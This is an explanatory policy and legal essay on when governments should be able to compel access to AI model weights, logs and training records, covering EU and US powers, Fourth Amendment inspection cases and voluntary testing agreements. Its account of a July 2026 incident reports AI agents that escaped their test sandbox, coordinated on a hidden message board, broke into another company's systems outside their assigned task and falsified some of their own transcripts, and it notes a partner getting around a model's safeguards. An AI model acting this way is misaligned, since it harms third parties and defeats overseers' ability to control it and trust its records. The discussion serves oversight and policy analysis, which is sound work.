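# When Regulators Should Be Able to Compel Access to AI Model Weights and Internals

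## Model internals, forms of access and levels of suspicion

An AI model of the kind behind ChatGPT or Claude is a very large file of numbers, together with the software that runs it. Most leading developers keep that file to themselves and sell only its use, so customers see the model's answers but not the processing on the company's machines that produces them. The answers don't show some of what a government might want to know, such as whether the developer trained the model on illegal material or released it despite seeing a warning sign in its own tests. How much should a government have to establish before it can force the developer to open the model and related records to inspection?

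On 2 August 2026 the European Commission gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can request information and documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures, and fine a provider up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In the United States any such power must comply with the Fourth Amendment, which limits searches and seizures. The debate mostly concerns frontier developers, companies that train models at or near the highest level of capability. Each statute defines that range differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) includes systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

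### What there is to inspect

"Internals" means everything about a model that its users do not see: weights, activations, unfiltered reasoning text, logs, training records and source code. An inspector can do quite different things with each.

Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns input into output. RAND, a US research institute, uses the word for all the learnable parameters that training produces. An inspector would learn almost nothing from reading them, but anyone who has the weights can run the model as often as they like and compare one version with the next. They can also fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning sometimes brings back abilities that the developer had tried to remove.

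Activations are the intermediate values that a model computes as it turns a particular input into an output. Unlike the weights, they change with each input and are discarded almost immediately. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, a guide to investigating AI incidents, count activations among the evidence that companies rarely save. An investigator who has the weights and the exact input can usually recompute them, which is one reason it matters whether anyone kept the input.

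*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how activations can help an inspector who suspects that a chatbot panders to its users' politics. If the inspector tries to rule this out by testing the chatbot's answers, they can only collect cases in which it did not pander. Access to the activations lets the inspector train a small classifier, known as a probe, to guess from them whether the user has come across as conservative or liberal. If no probe can do this, that is better evidence that the chatbot is even-handed, because the information it would need to pander does not seem to be in the activations. The inference is only as good as the probe, and Casper and colleagues concede that such methods are still imperfect.

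Reasoning text, or "chain of thought", consists of the intermediate steps that many models write out before they answer. It is much easier to read than activations. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, a large group of OpenAI's agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation organisation METR sent two of its staff and a contracted researcher to investigate. Their account, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), draws on about 1,300 transcripts that include the raw reasoning. The transcripts show agents recognising that the attack lay outside their assigned tasks and joining it anyway. A record of their actions alone would not have shown that they recognised this. But the agents had also worked on falsifying their own transcripts, and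 had succeeded on a small scale in parts of roughly 7 percent of those that METR evaluated, so an inspector cannot simply assume that such a record is accurate.

Logs of a deployed system record the prompts it received, the standing instructions in force, the documents it retrieved and the actions it took. Dehghantanha and Homayoun work through a hypothetical case in which a financial firm's AI assistant starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm, which rents the model from a developer, can check its logs for a planted instruction or a corrupted document, but only the developer can check whether someone poisoned the fine-tuning data. An outside regulator with access to neither the logs nor the data would have to guess at the cause from the harmful answers, so its conclusions would be weak.

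Training records and source code show how the developer made the model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, grade the possible disclosures, from just a list of excluded topics and websites to a numerical breakdown of the dataset and controlled searches of the data itself. Their fullest level also includes complete reports of internal tests. For a regulator asking whether a company broke the law, those reports may well matter more than anything inside the model, because they could help show what the company knew before release.

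### Querying, examining and copying

Researchers describe depth of access with terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals or logs, such as the probability the model gave each possible next word. White-box access extends to the weights and everything computed from them.

Researchers define these categories differently. Charnock and colleagues include raw reasoning text in black-box access, although ordinary users may never see it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use "grey-box" for an investigator who has logs and prompts but cannot see inside the model. Casper and colleagues put source code, training data and internal test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box", because an auditor could have all the weights and none of these. A statute that granted "grey-box access" without defining it would invite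 a lawsuit over what the phrase includes.

Researchers also disagree about how deep an inspector's access needs to be. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit and as less risky than deeper access. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026), Goyal, Cen and Ho found that the value of deeper access depends heavily on what the auditor is looking for.

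The scale also omits where the model is during an inspection, which matters more for security. Three acts should be distinguished.

Querying means sending inputs to the model and collecting its outputs. An inspector can do this remotely through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another, so the weights stay where they are.

Examining means studying internals on the developer's own systems, with no copy leaving them. Lawyers and engineers call this on-premises access when the inspector is physically there, as METR's team was at OpenAI for six days. Examining does not always include querying. Goyal and colleagues point out that METR's team read a great deal of reasoning text but could not query the main model involved in the attack.

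Copying means that the government, or someone working for it, receives the weights. This differs in kind from the other two forms of access. Customers who use a model through an interface cannot access its weights, as NTIA, the US Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, explains. People who download the weights can run the model on their own hardware, remove its safeguards and pass it on. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by an international group of experts, stresses that nobody can recall weights after a public release, and that stolen weights would pose similar risks. A government copy is not a public release, but it creates a second place from which the weights could be leaked or stolen.

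Casper and colleagues give good reason to doubt the common assumption that serious inspection requires a copy of the model. They compare full white-box access, technique by technique, with "de facto white-box" access, in which an auditor may run any process on the model but cannot take the parameters away. Both allow fine-tuning, probing and the strongest methods of searching for inputs that make the model fail. The only difference in their comparison is that full access lets the auditor copy the parameters. A government that wants a copy therefore has to justify it on other grounds, for example that it does not trust the developer's machines to show the real model. However, building an interface for de facto access that is both flexible enough and secure enough remains an open research problem.

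### The tools of compulsion

Governments have six main tools for getting access to any of this against a company's wishes, ordered here roughly from least to most intrusive.

An information request is a written demand for documents or answers. The company gathers the material itself, so the regulator depends on the company's honesty and on penalties for false or incomplete replies. A subpoena is a formal order to produce documents or testimony. Many US agencies can issue one without a judge's approval, but they generally have to ask a court to enforce it if the recipient refuses.

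In an ordered evaluation, the regulator requires the developer to let officials or appointed experts test the model itself. The depth of the tests depends on the order. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to anything from an API to the weights. In an inspection of premises, officials enter the company's offices or data centres, where they can look at systems and records and question staff. The company has less control over what they find there.

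A criminal search goes further, because police can look for evidence without the company's cooperation and take it away. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026) explains that, under US law, a search occurs when the government obtains information by physically intruding on a protected area, or when it violates an expectation of privacy that society regards as reasonable. It defines a seizure of property as a meaningful interference with someone's possession of it. Resident inspectors are officials whom a regulator stations at a company for the long term, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. Their continuous presence can be intrusive even if they are not aggressive.

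This ranking holds only if the tools are used to get similar material, because the same type of power can give shallow or deep access. For example, a subpoena for a complete copy of the weights would expose a developer to far more risk than a visit by two officials who read safety logs on a company laptop.

### Triggers, and who decides

A trigger is the fact or finding that must exist before a regulator may use a power. The lowest level requires no trigger, so the regulator may inspect because a set date has arrived or because the company belongs to a class that the law covers. The next level requires the material to be relevant to something the agency is entitled to investigate, but the company holding it need not be under suspicion. Reasonable grounds require specific facts that point to a breach, though the facts need not show that one is likely. Laws word this standard in many ways,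 and the wording can matter.

Probable cause, the US standard for criminal searches, is a fair probability, based on specific facts, that a search will find evidence of a crime. According to the Congressional Research Service, a search or seizure must be reasonable, which ordinarily requires a warrant supported by probable cause. One complication is the administrative warrant for regulatory inspections, which a judge can grant either on specific evidence of a violation or under a neutral inspection plan.

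Imminent danger usually appears at the top of such lists. It concerns how bad the harm would be and how soon it would arrive, whereas the other triggers concern the strength of the evidence against a company. Danger can therefore be a reason to act on weaker evidence. For example, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests, the European Commission can keep a model off the market on a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that holds at first sight but that fuller inquiry may overturn. This power does not let the Commission look inside the model, but a legislature could attach the same trigger to access.

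A legislature can set the depth of access and the level of suspicion required for it independently. For example, it could allow deep access without any suspicion. Each cell below describes a rule that a legislature could write, whether or not any has.

| | No suspicion | Reasonable grounds | Probable cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | Officials test every new model before release | Officials test one model after reports of harmful answers | Police test a model for evidence of a suspected crime |
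| Examining internals on the developer's systems | Resident inspectors read logs as routine | Experts study activations and logs after an incident | Police search records on site under a warrant |
| Receiving a copy of the weights | Every developer deposits its weights with an agency | An agency demands one model's weights after signs of falsified tests | Police seize the servers that hold the weights |

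US law already sets different thresholds for different kinds of material. Under the Stored Communications Act, the government needs anything from a subpoena to a warrant to obtain emails and other data that service providers hold, depending on the category of information.

The table leaves out a third choice, which is who decides whether the trigger has been met and how far the inspection may go. An agency can decide for itself, as the Commission does when it adopts a decision requesting access to a model. That is fast, but the agency is then judging its own request. A judge is more detached but will probably know less about AI. An independent auditor, a private body with technical staff, could decide what it needs to see as the work goes on, but it would need a statute or a contract to make a company comply. None of these three was in charge in the Hugging Face case. The investigation covered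 seven questions agreed with OpenAI, which could redact any non-public information from the published account except the general scope and terms of the work. METR reports that OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions, except where the account notes otherwise.

There are five positions on these choices. Supporters of voluntary access would leave the terms to agreements between developers and evaluators. Those who want warrants and individual suspicion would require officials to persuade a judge, normally with specific evidence about the company, before they see any internals. Under escalating powers, the approach of the EU AI Act, a regulator starts with documents and moves on to the model if the documents are not enough. A fourth group would have independent auditors examine the internals and report their conclusions to the government and the public. Advocates of standing access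 want a regulator to have continuing access to every frontier developer, including those it does not suspect of anything.

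## The case for voluntary access

Supporters of voluntary access point out that a developer's own staff know which logs exist, which have gaps and what the strange entries mean. A government can order them to hand over documents, but it can't easily force them to be helpful. An inspection the company has agreed to can begin within days, with engineers on hand to explain the data, while a company that resists can spend months in court disputing which records count as logs.

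The US government already learns a good deal about AI models through voluntary agreements with developers, under which its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates their models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI date from August 2024 and that CAISI has since renegotiated them. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced, unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, which lets testers measure what a model can do instead of how often it refuses. A law could require developers to supply these versions, but officials would have to know that a version exists before they could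 ask for it. NIST's announcement does not mention access to weights or any penalty for a company that withdraws.

Trump administration officials defend voluntary access as good for innovation. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), rejects "overly burdensome regulation" and makes collaboration with the private sector official policy. The White House has said Trump is working "hand-in-hand with American industry", as quoted in JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026). Chris Fall, CAISI's director, said in May that the new agreements would help the centre expand its work in the public interest.

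The companies' positions are more mixed. OpenAI has supported voluntary disclosure mainly by example. It says in its technical report on the Hugging Face incident that it published the details so that the wider industry could learn from them. Anthropic has a testing agreement with CAISI, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, also wants the government to have compulsory powers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, cites an essay in which Amodei called for officials to be able to prevent or discourage a model's release if outside assessors find its risks unacceptable. This would be a power over release, not inspection, though officials would need some access to a model to use that power sensibly.

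Companies may also disclose more problems when access is voluntary. If every report of a misbehaving model gave officials grounds to demand its weights, a company's lawyers would have good reason to recommend fewer reports, narrower internal investigations and shorter retention of logs. They could also run more of each investigation through outside counsel, because US law often protects material prepared for lawyers from compelled disclosure. The loss of information would be greatest for models used only inside a company, since customers and journalists are unlikely to notice when one goes wrong.

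Some evidence suggests that companies will disclose embarrassing incidents. In August 2026 Meta became the third major developer, after OpenAI and Anthropic, to disclose that one of its models had breached another company's systems during safety testing, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. But in all three cases a victim might have disclosed the breach first. The disclosures are therefore weak evidence of whether developers would report incidents that never leave their own networks.

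### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face and invited outsiders to study it, so the incident should be a favourable test of voluntary access. It began with ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents try to exploit known software flaws. OpenAI ran the evaluation in an environment it had designed to keep agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got around both restrictions through an internal server that supplied them with software packages. The dates below come from OpenAI's report.

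| 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Agents in training runs leave messages for one another on the server and reach the internet through it | An internal team sees some of this activity around 26 May |
| 26–27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run gain administrator control of the server | An alert leads responders to the test; on-call staff advise that they need not stop it |
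| 4–7 July | Heavy agent activity knocks the server offline | Responders find the compromise, rebuild the server and restart cybersecurity tests on 7 July |
| 8–13 July | Agents get back onto the internet, set up a new message board and, from 11 July, break into Hugging Face | OpenAI does not detect the intrusion |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the incident has affected its own data |
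| 19–20 July | Agents take control of more of OpenAI's own infrastructure | An alert prompts OpenAI to stop the tests; a day later it links its agents to the Hugging Face break-in |
| 21 July | The public learns of OpenAI's role | OpenAI discloses the incident |

METR counted roughly 1,200 agents that used the main message board, about 700 of which joined the attack. They ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories. Most of the activity came from a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used and the company never intended to release. Rules that apply only when a model goes on sale would not have covered that model.

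OpenAI moved quickly once it understood what had happened. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public a day later, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model. But OpenAI took nine days after the first break-in to discover that its agents were responsible. By then Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and begun its own investigation, so keeping quiet would have been risky as well as wrong. OpenAI admits that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It also estimates that the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

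The delay shows a weakness in any arrangement that relies on developers to report incidents, because they can't report what they haven't noticed or have misunderstood. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the server as a message board, but OpenAI reports that the leaders in charge of incident response still hadn't recognized the significance of this in early July.

It is less clear that compulsory powers would have worked better. A regulator that needed reasonable grounds to demand access would have had none in May or June, because nobody outside the company knew about the warning signs. A resident inspector might have seen the June alert, but might also have agreed with the on-call staff that the test could continue.

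### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI's agreement with METR shows how much access a company can grant voluntarily. They agreed the terms on 29 July, eight days after OpenAI's public disclosure. That evening Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, began work at OpenAI. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back on 5–6 and 15–16 August, for a total of six days. The team talked in some depth with nine of OpenAI's researchers. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. A contested subpoena is unlikely to have produced as much cooperation so quickly.

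The repeat visits mattered because they gave the team many more transcripts. On the first visit, the team began with about 80 that OpenAI had selected, and OpenAI added about 200 more before the visit ended. METR asked for a broader set on 3 August, but OpenAI chose to proceed with what it had already shared because gathering the rest would take substantial extra time. In its second draft, the team warned that it could be missing important events, and OpenAI's own check found that the transcripts covered only about 30 percent of the relevant activity. OpenAI assembled a much fuller set for the third visit, which brought the total to about 1,300.

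The investigators learned only on that third visit that agents had succeeded in altering some of their records. They would have missed this if the company had kept to the original two days. METR seems to have had little leverage beyond its ability to publish a report that described its own data as incomplete. Either that was enough in this case, or OpenAI wanted a better report. A company with more to hide might have accepted the caveat and not invited METR back.

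The investigators could not query the main model. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and that its own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant the investigators could not rerun the model under changed conditions to test their explanations of what the agents had done. They also could not search OpenAI's systems directly, so they had to request each dataset and rely partly on the company's account of how it had put the data together.

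There was also far too much material for three people to read, so the team left most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. That model had taken part in the attack, though it ran only about 5 percent of the agents involved. METR found errors in the analysis agents' work and could not rule out that those agents had misled it. An official inspector with a six-day deadline would have had the same problem, so this weakness comes from the amount of evidence rather than the voluntary terms.

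The terms did give OpenAI control over publication. The investigators' private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning text. OpenAI limited the published version to 30 to protect its intellectual property, and the team paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also used its right to redact the report to remove details of how it had trained the main model and how parts of its testing system worked.

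The seven agreed questions covered:

- which models took part;
- what instructions they had;
- the sequence of their main actions;
- their reasoning;
- whether they tried to conceal what they did;
- how far they worked together;
- whether the design of the test contributed.

OpenAI asked for the last question and set the study period as 26 June to 13 July. The agreement left out how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and the later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation and its plans to fix the problems.

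These exclusions matter most to a regulator. An official asking whether OpenAI had been negligent would probably start with the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, which the investigators had no mandate to assess. OpenAI published its own report on the same day as METR's, but the investigators had not seen it beforehand and had not agreed to check its claims. The investigation is therefore good evidence about the agents but much weaker evidence about the company.

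METR nonetheless believes that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent", and praises OpenAI for bringing in outsiders while the company's own investigation was still under way. In a footnote, METR adds that its work depends on good relationships with developers. The team was aware that "we might incentivize AI developers not to bring external researchers in" after future incidents. METR acknowledges that this concern affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive claims.

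METR deserves credit for disclosing this, and the footnote supports both sides of the argument. People who know these companies well believe that a harsh report could keep them from being invited back. That is evidence that developers' willingness to cooperate is fragile, but also a reason not to rely solely on inspectors whom developers invite. An agency with a legal right of entry would not need to worry about another invitation. Goodwill may also not have been the only reason for OpenAI's openness, since US states issued subpoenas and the EU made requests after the incident.

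### The June 2026 order and the action against Anthropic

By the time of the incident, the US government had already adopted voluntary access as its policy for the most capable models. Section 3 of the executive order of 2 June directed officials to create a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, which the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would use to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Officials also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days. Under the text in the Federal Register, that period comes before release to "other trusted partners", whom the government would help to choose, rather than before public release, as many summaries say. Officials could therefore see a model well before the public does.

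The order requires protection for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It does not specify whether "access" means an interface or a copy of the weights, which leaves the most sensitive question to the framework. It also states that nothing in the section authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. An analysis in Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed either requirement without statutory authority. Another writer in the journal, discussing what the order got right, considers the cyber benchmark a sound basis for reviewing models but regrets that the administration would not make the review binding.

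Ten days later the Commerce Department used a different power. In a letter that Anthropic received at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, it ordered the company to suspend access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those on its own staff. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply.

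Rozenshtein sets out both sides' accounts. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had shown how to get around Fable's safeguards. He said officials acted only after Anthropic refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaw was narrow and had exposed only a few minor software vulnerabilities, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

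The legal basis was also uncertain. Commerce had not published it, but was most likely relying on export rules that let it impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter. As Rozenshtein notes, those rules have not traditionally covered foreigners' remote use of American software, and in January the House of Representatives passed a bill that would extend them to it. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog also describes the rules as a strained fit. No court settled the question, because Anthropic negotiated instead of suing. Commerce let a limited group of vetted users back onto Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June.

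The letter changed what a developer risks by refusing access, although it gave officials no view of Anthropic's weights or logs. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and said publicly that it did so at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. According to an Axios report cited in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

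The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that these events amount to a licensing system that is voluntary in name only. It points out that Congress has not authorised one and that no published standard limits how officials might favour a friendly company or punish a critic. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank with a different outlook, similarly describes the testing programme as an involuntary approval regime and treats the Fable and GPT-5.6 episodes as confirmation. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* goes further, calling the result the worst version of licensing because the government acted after release and without agreed thresholds.

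Most of the evidence for this view is the order of events. OpenAI acknowledged a request, not a threat, and Rozenshtein reports that the government had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable abilities. "Licensing" may even be too generous a word, because a licensing law normally includes published criteria and a way to appeal. But the critics don't need to prove that officials threatened anyone, because after 12 June any developer deciding whether to turn down a request knew that the government could take a product off the market in an afternoon. HSF Kramer tells its clients that staying out of the framework now carries significant risk.

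The episode also weakens the argument that companies will be candid if candour doesn't lead to seizure. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic had given the government a preview of the model before release and had worked with it to reduce the risks. Anthropic still lost control of its product. If Sacks's account is right, other companies have less reason to fear being candid, because Anthropic's trouble began when it refused to fix a flaw, not when it shared a model. Either way, a company can't rely on the terms of a voluntary arrangement if the government can use an unrelated power when they disagree.

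### A framework that only participants can read

The administration finished the framework on time but did not publish it. On 4 August officials briefed major technology companies, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only companies taking part would receive the details. Semafor had reported that people expected the framework to mirror evaluations already under way. One of the few other details to emerge is that the plan would exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to the headline of Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026).

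This secrecy is a problem for voluntary access because a company outside the existing arrangements can't sensibly agree to terms it hasn't seen. Critics cited by Nolan warn that the US government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start, because early access to a strong model is valuable and the government helps choose who receives it.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the text in August under the Freedom of Information Act and then sued. Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the group wants to see the framework that the White House could use to review advanced models. On 30 October the government replied that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the records include a seven-page document dated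 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information reports in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* that the government refused despite an agreement with the group in September.

In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covers and whether it prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two criticisms are not independent. Without the framework's text, nobody outside the process can tell whether participants offer an interface, logs or weights, or what happens to a company that declines.

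CAISI's results have also become harder to see. In June officials told the centre to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the order, according to unnamed sources in a Wall Street Journal story relayed by Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. METR's agreement with OpenAI had limits, but it guaranteed that the public would learn the general scope and terms of the inspection.

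## The case for warrants and individual suspicion in US law

People who want warrants for AI inspections think officials should have to convince someone neutral, preferably with specific evidence about the company, before they can see its internals. They worry about the kind of discretion officials had in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to its newest models. That order was an export control rather than a search, but officials weighed the evidence, chose the remedy and set a 90-minute deadline without asking a judge. *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), a law-review article on tracking the computing power used to train AI, warns that the wrong rules could create a "government backdoor" into private data.

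The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures. It also forbids warrants without probable cause, and requires each warrant to describe where officials will search and what they may seize. Its drafters were responding to British customs officers in the American colonies, who carried writs that let them search at large for smuggled goods. Merchants were among those who resented these searches most, and that history helped persuade the Supreme Court in *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978) that the Amendment protects businesses as well as homes. Courts still strike down "general warrants", which the Congressional Research Service describes as giving officials so much discretion that they can rummage. An order to hand over everything about every AI model would closely resemble a general warrant.

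### The inspection cases

The modern law of inspections began with a San Francisco tenant named Camara. In November 1963, a city housing inspector on a routine annual visit learned that Camara was living at the back of the ground floor he leased, which the inspector believed the building's permit did not allow. Inspectors asked to enter three times, and Camara refused each time because they had no warrant. The city prosecuted him for refusing, a crime that carried up to six months in jail.

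In *Camara v. Municipal Court* (1967), the Supreme Court held that Camara had a constitutional right to refuse a warrantless inspection of his home. An earlier ruling had treated safety inspections as barely affecting the interests that the Fourth Amendment protects, since inspectors are not looking for evidence of a crime. The Court thought it odd to give people full protection only when officials suspect them of a crime. It was also troubled that Camara couldn't tell whether the city needed to inspect his home, how far the inspector was allowed to go, or whether the inspector had proper authority, and that he could find out only by refusing and risking a conviction. The city pointed to rules requiring inspectors to show credentials and come at reasonable times, but the Court answered that "broad statutory safeguards are no substitute for individualized review".

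On the same day, the Supreme Court in *See v. City of Seattle* (1967) applied this reasoning to a locked commercial warehouse, whose owner had received a suspended $100 fine for turning away a fire inspector. Officials now needed a warrant to enter the private parts of business premises without consent. But the Court said that officials may have good reason to inspect businesses in many more situations than homes. It also did not question licensing schemes that require an inspection before a company opens for business or markets a product, though companies could still challenge such schemes as unreasonable. A law requiring inspection before a model's release might count as one of these schemes. If a company never sells a model, the licence would need to be tied to the company's operations instead.

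*Barlow's* concerned an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. In September 1975, an inspector from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, asked to see the working areas. Mr Barlow asked whether anyone had complained about his company. Nobody had; the business had come up in the agency's selection process. Barlow turned the inspector away, even though the statute allowed inspections without a warrant.

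The Supreme Court sided with him, five votes to three. Its main objection was that the statute gave officials, especially those in the field, "almost unbridled discretion" over when to search and whom. OSHA argued that warrants would give employers time to hide violations. The Court replied that an inspector who was turned away could get a warrant *ex parte*, meaning without notifying the employer, and return unannounced.

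The most recent of the four cases involved records, which makes it the closest to an inspection of an AI developer's logs. Los Angeles required hotels to keep a register of guests and show it to any police officer who asked. An operator who refused could be arrested on the spot and faced up to six months in jail and a $1,000 fine. A group of motel operators sued, and in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015) the Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule by five votes to four. The rule gave operators no chance of "precompliance review", in which a neutral decision-maker considers an objection before the business is penalized for refusing. Without that review, the majority reasoned, police could search a motel ten times a day for three months, find nothing, and still punish the owner for objecting to the next search.

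Little, in *An "opportunity for precompliance review" is constitutionally required*, concludes that most government inspection programmes must now offer businesses a chance to have a demand reviewed before they must comply. The reviewer can be an administrative law judge within the executive branch rather than a court, and the review happens only if the business objects. People who want a court to approve every inspection of a model's internals are therefore asking for more than the majority required.

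Los Angeles also argued that hotels were a "closely regulated" industry, a category of business that officials may sometimes inspect without a warrant. The majority replied that in 45 years the Court had put only four industries in that category:

- liquor sales;
- firearms dealing;
- mining;
- automobile junkyards.

The Supreme Court refused to add hotels to its list of closely regulated industries because nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". The majority wrote that if general business regulation were enough, it would be hard to think of a business that didn't qualify, and cited a brief from Google in support. AI developers are not on the list either, but they would find it harder than hotel owners to deny that their work is risky. Advocates of standing access start their argument from that risk.

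### Warrants without suspicion

Camara argued that the city needed both a warrant and probable cause to believe that his own home violated the housing code. The Supreme Court required the warrant but not suspicion of his particular home, so both sides of the AI debate can cite the case.

If a city could inspect only buildings it already suspected, the Court explained, it would never find most of the dangerous ones. It therefore held that a judge may issue an inspection warrant when "reasonable legislative or administrative standards" are met for a particular building. Those standards could be based on the time since the last inspection, the type of building, or the condition of the whole neighbourhood. In *Barlow's* the Court confirmed that this applied to businesses. A business could insist on a warrant, but OSHA could obtain one without suspecting that business, by showing that a general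 plan drawn from neutral sources had selected it. OSHA could also justify a warrant with specific evidence of a violation.

This is a problem for anyone who wants individual suspicion to be a constitutional requirement for AI inspections. They can still argue that the reasoning in *Camara* doesn't extend to AI. The Court gave three reasons for accepting an inspection plan in place of individual suspicion, and some apply to AI developers better than others.

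One reason was that the public and the courts had long accepted housing inspections. Compulsory inspection of AI models has no such history. Another was that these inspections were "neither personal in nature nor aimed at the discovery of evidence of crime". That is doubtful for the logs of a deployed chatbot, which contain customers' conversations. As of May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, federal courts had apparently not decided whether users keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in their chatbot histories. The logs of a model in internal testing mostly record what staff and AI agents did, so a routine inspection plan would be easier to defend for unreleased models than for popular products.

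The Court's remaining reason fits AI very well. The Court observed that many hazards, such as faulty wiring, can't be seen from outside the building, and that the occupant may not recognise them either. This answers the common objection that warrants won't work for AI because outsiders can't show cause about something they can't see. A regulator that needed specific evidence would have had nothing to show a judge about OpenAI's agents in June 2026, but one with an inspection plan could have got a warrant once OpenAI's turn for inspection came.

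Employees can sometimes supply the missing evidence. In *Barlow's* the Court noted that workers were free to report violations and that the government could use what they said, although their presence in the workplace did not entitle inspectors to enter without a warrant. A worker in a plumbing business can see that a machine is missing a guard, but an AI researcher may see only a small part of what hundreds of agents did overnight. A rule that depends on tips will therefore miss problems that nobody at the company has understood.

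Dissenting justices thought a warrant without suspicion was hardly a warrant. In *See*, Justice Clark called it a "newfangled" invention that magistrates would rubber-stamp, and he wanted inspections to continue without warrants. In *Barlow's*, Justice Stevens objected that the majority had ignored the plain words of the clause requiring probable cause. Both objections have some merit, Stevens's about the text and Clark's about what judges would do. If an inspection plan covers every developer above a certain size once a year, the judge can check little except the size and the date.

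Clark also worried about the workload, citing a voluntary home inspection scheme in Portland, Oregon, where about one household in six had turned inspectors away. Workload matters much less for AI, because there are few frontier developers and a judge could spend a whole day on each application. The most useful part of the judge's review would be considering what inspectors could do once inside.

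### What a warrant for a frontier developer would say

According to the majority in *Barlow's*, an inspection warrant should assure the owner that the search is reasonable, that a statute authorises it, and that it follows a plan with specific neutral criteria. It should also tell the owner what the inspectors are looking for and the limits of their search.

Compelling access would first require a statute, because the executive order of June 2026 provides only for voluntary access. If Congress gave an agency the power to inspect frontier developers for serious safety failures, the agency might make the two applications sketched in the table, one after the Hugging Face break-in and the other as part of a routine programme.

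| | Warrant based on evidence | Warrant based on a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Why this company | Its agents broke into another company's systems, as the victim's technical report describes | It has trained a model above a stated amount of computing power, and a year has passed since its last inspection |
| What inspectors may see | Alerts, transcripts and server logs from the tests that led to the break-in, within stated dates | Safety test results and incident records for every model now in training or internal use |
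| What they may do | Search those records on site, question the responders, query the models involved | Work through a published checklist that is the same for every developer |
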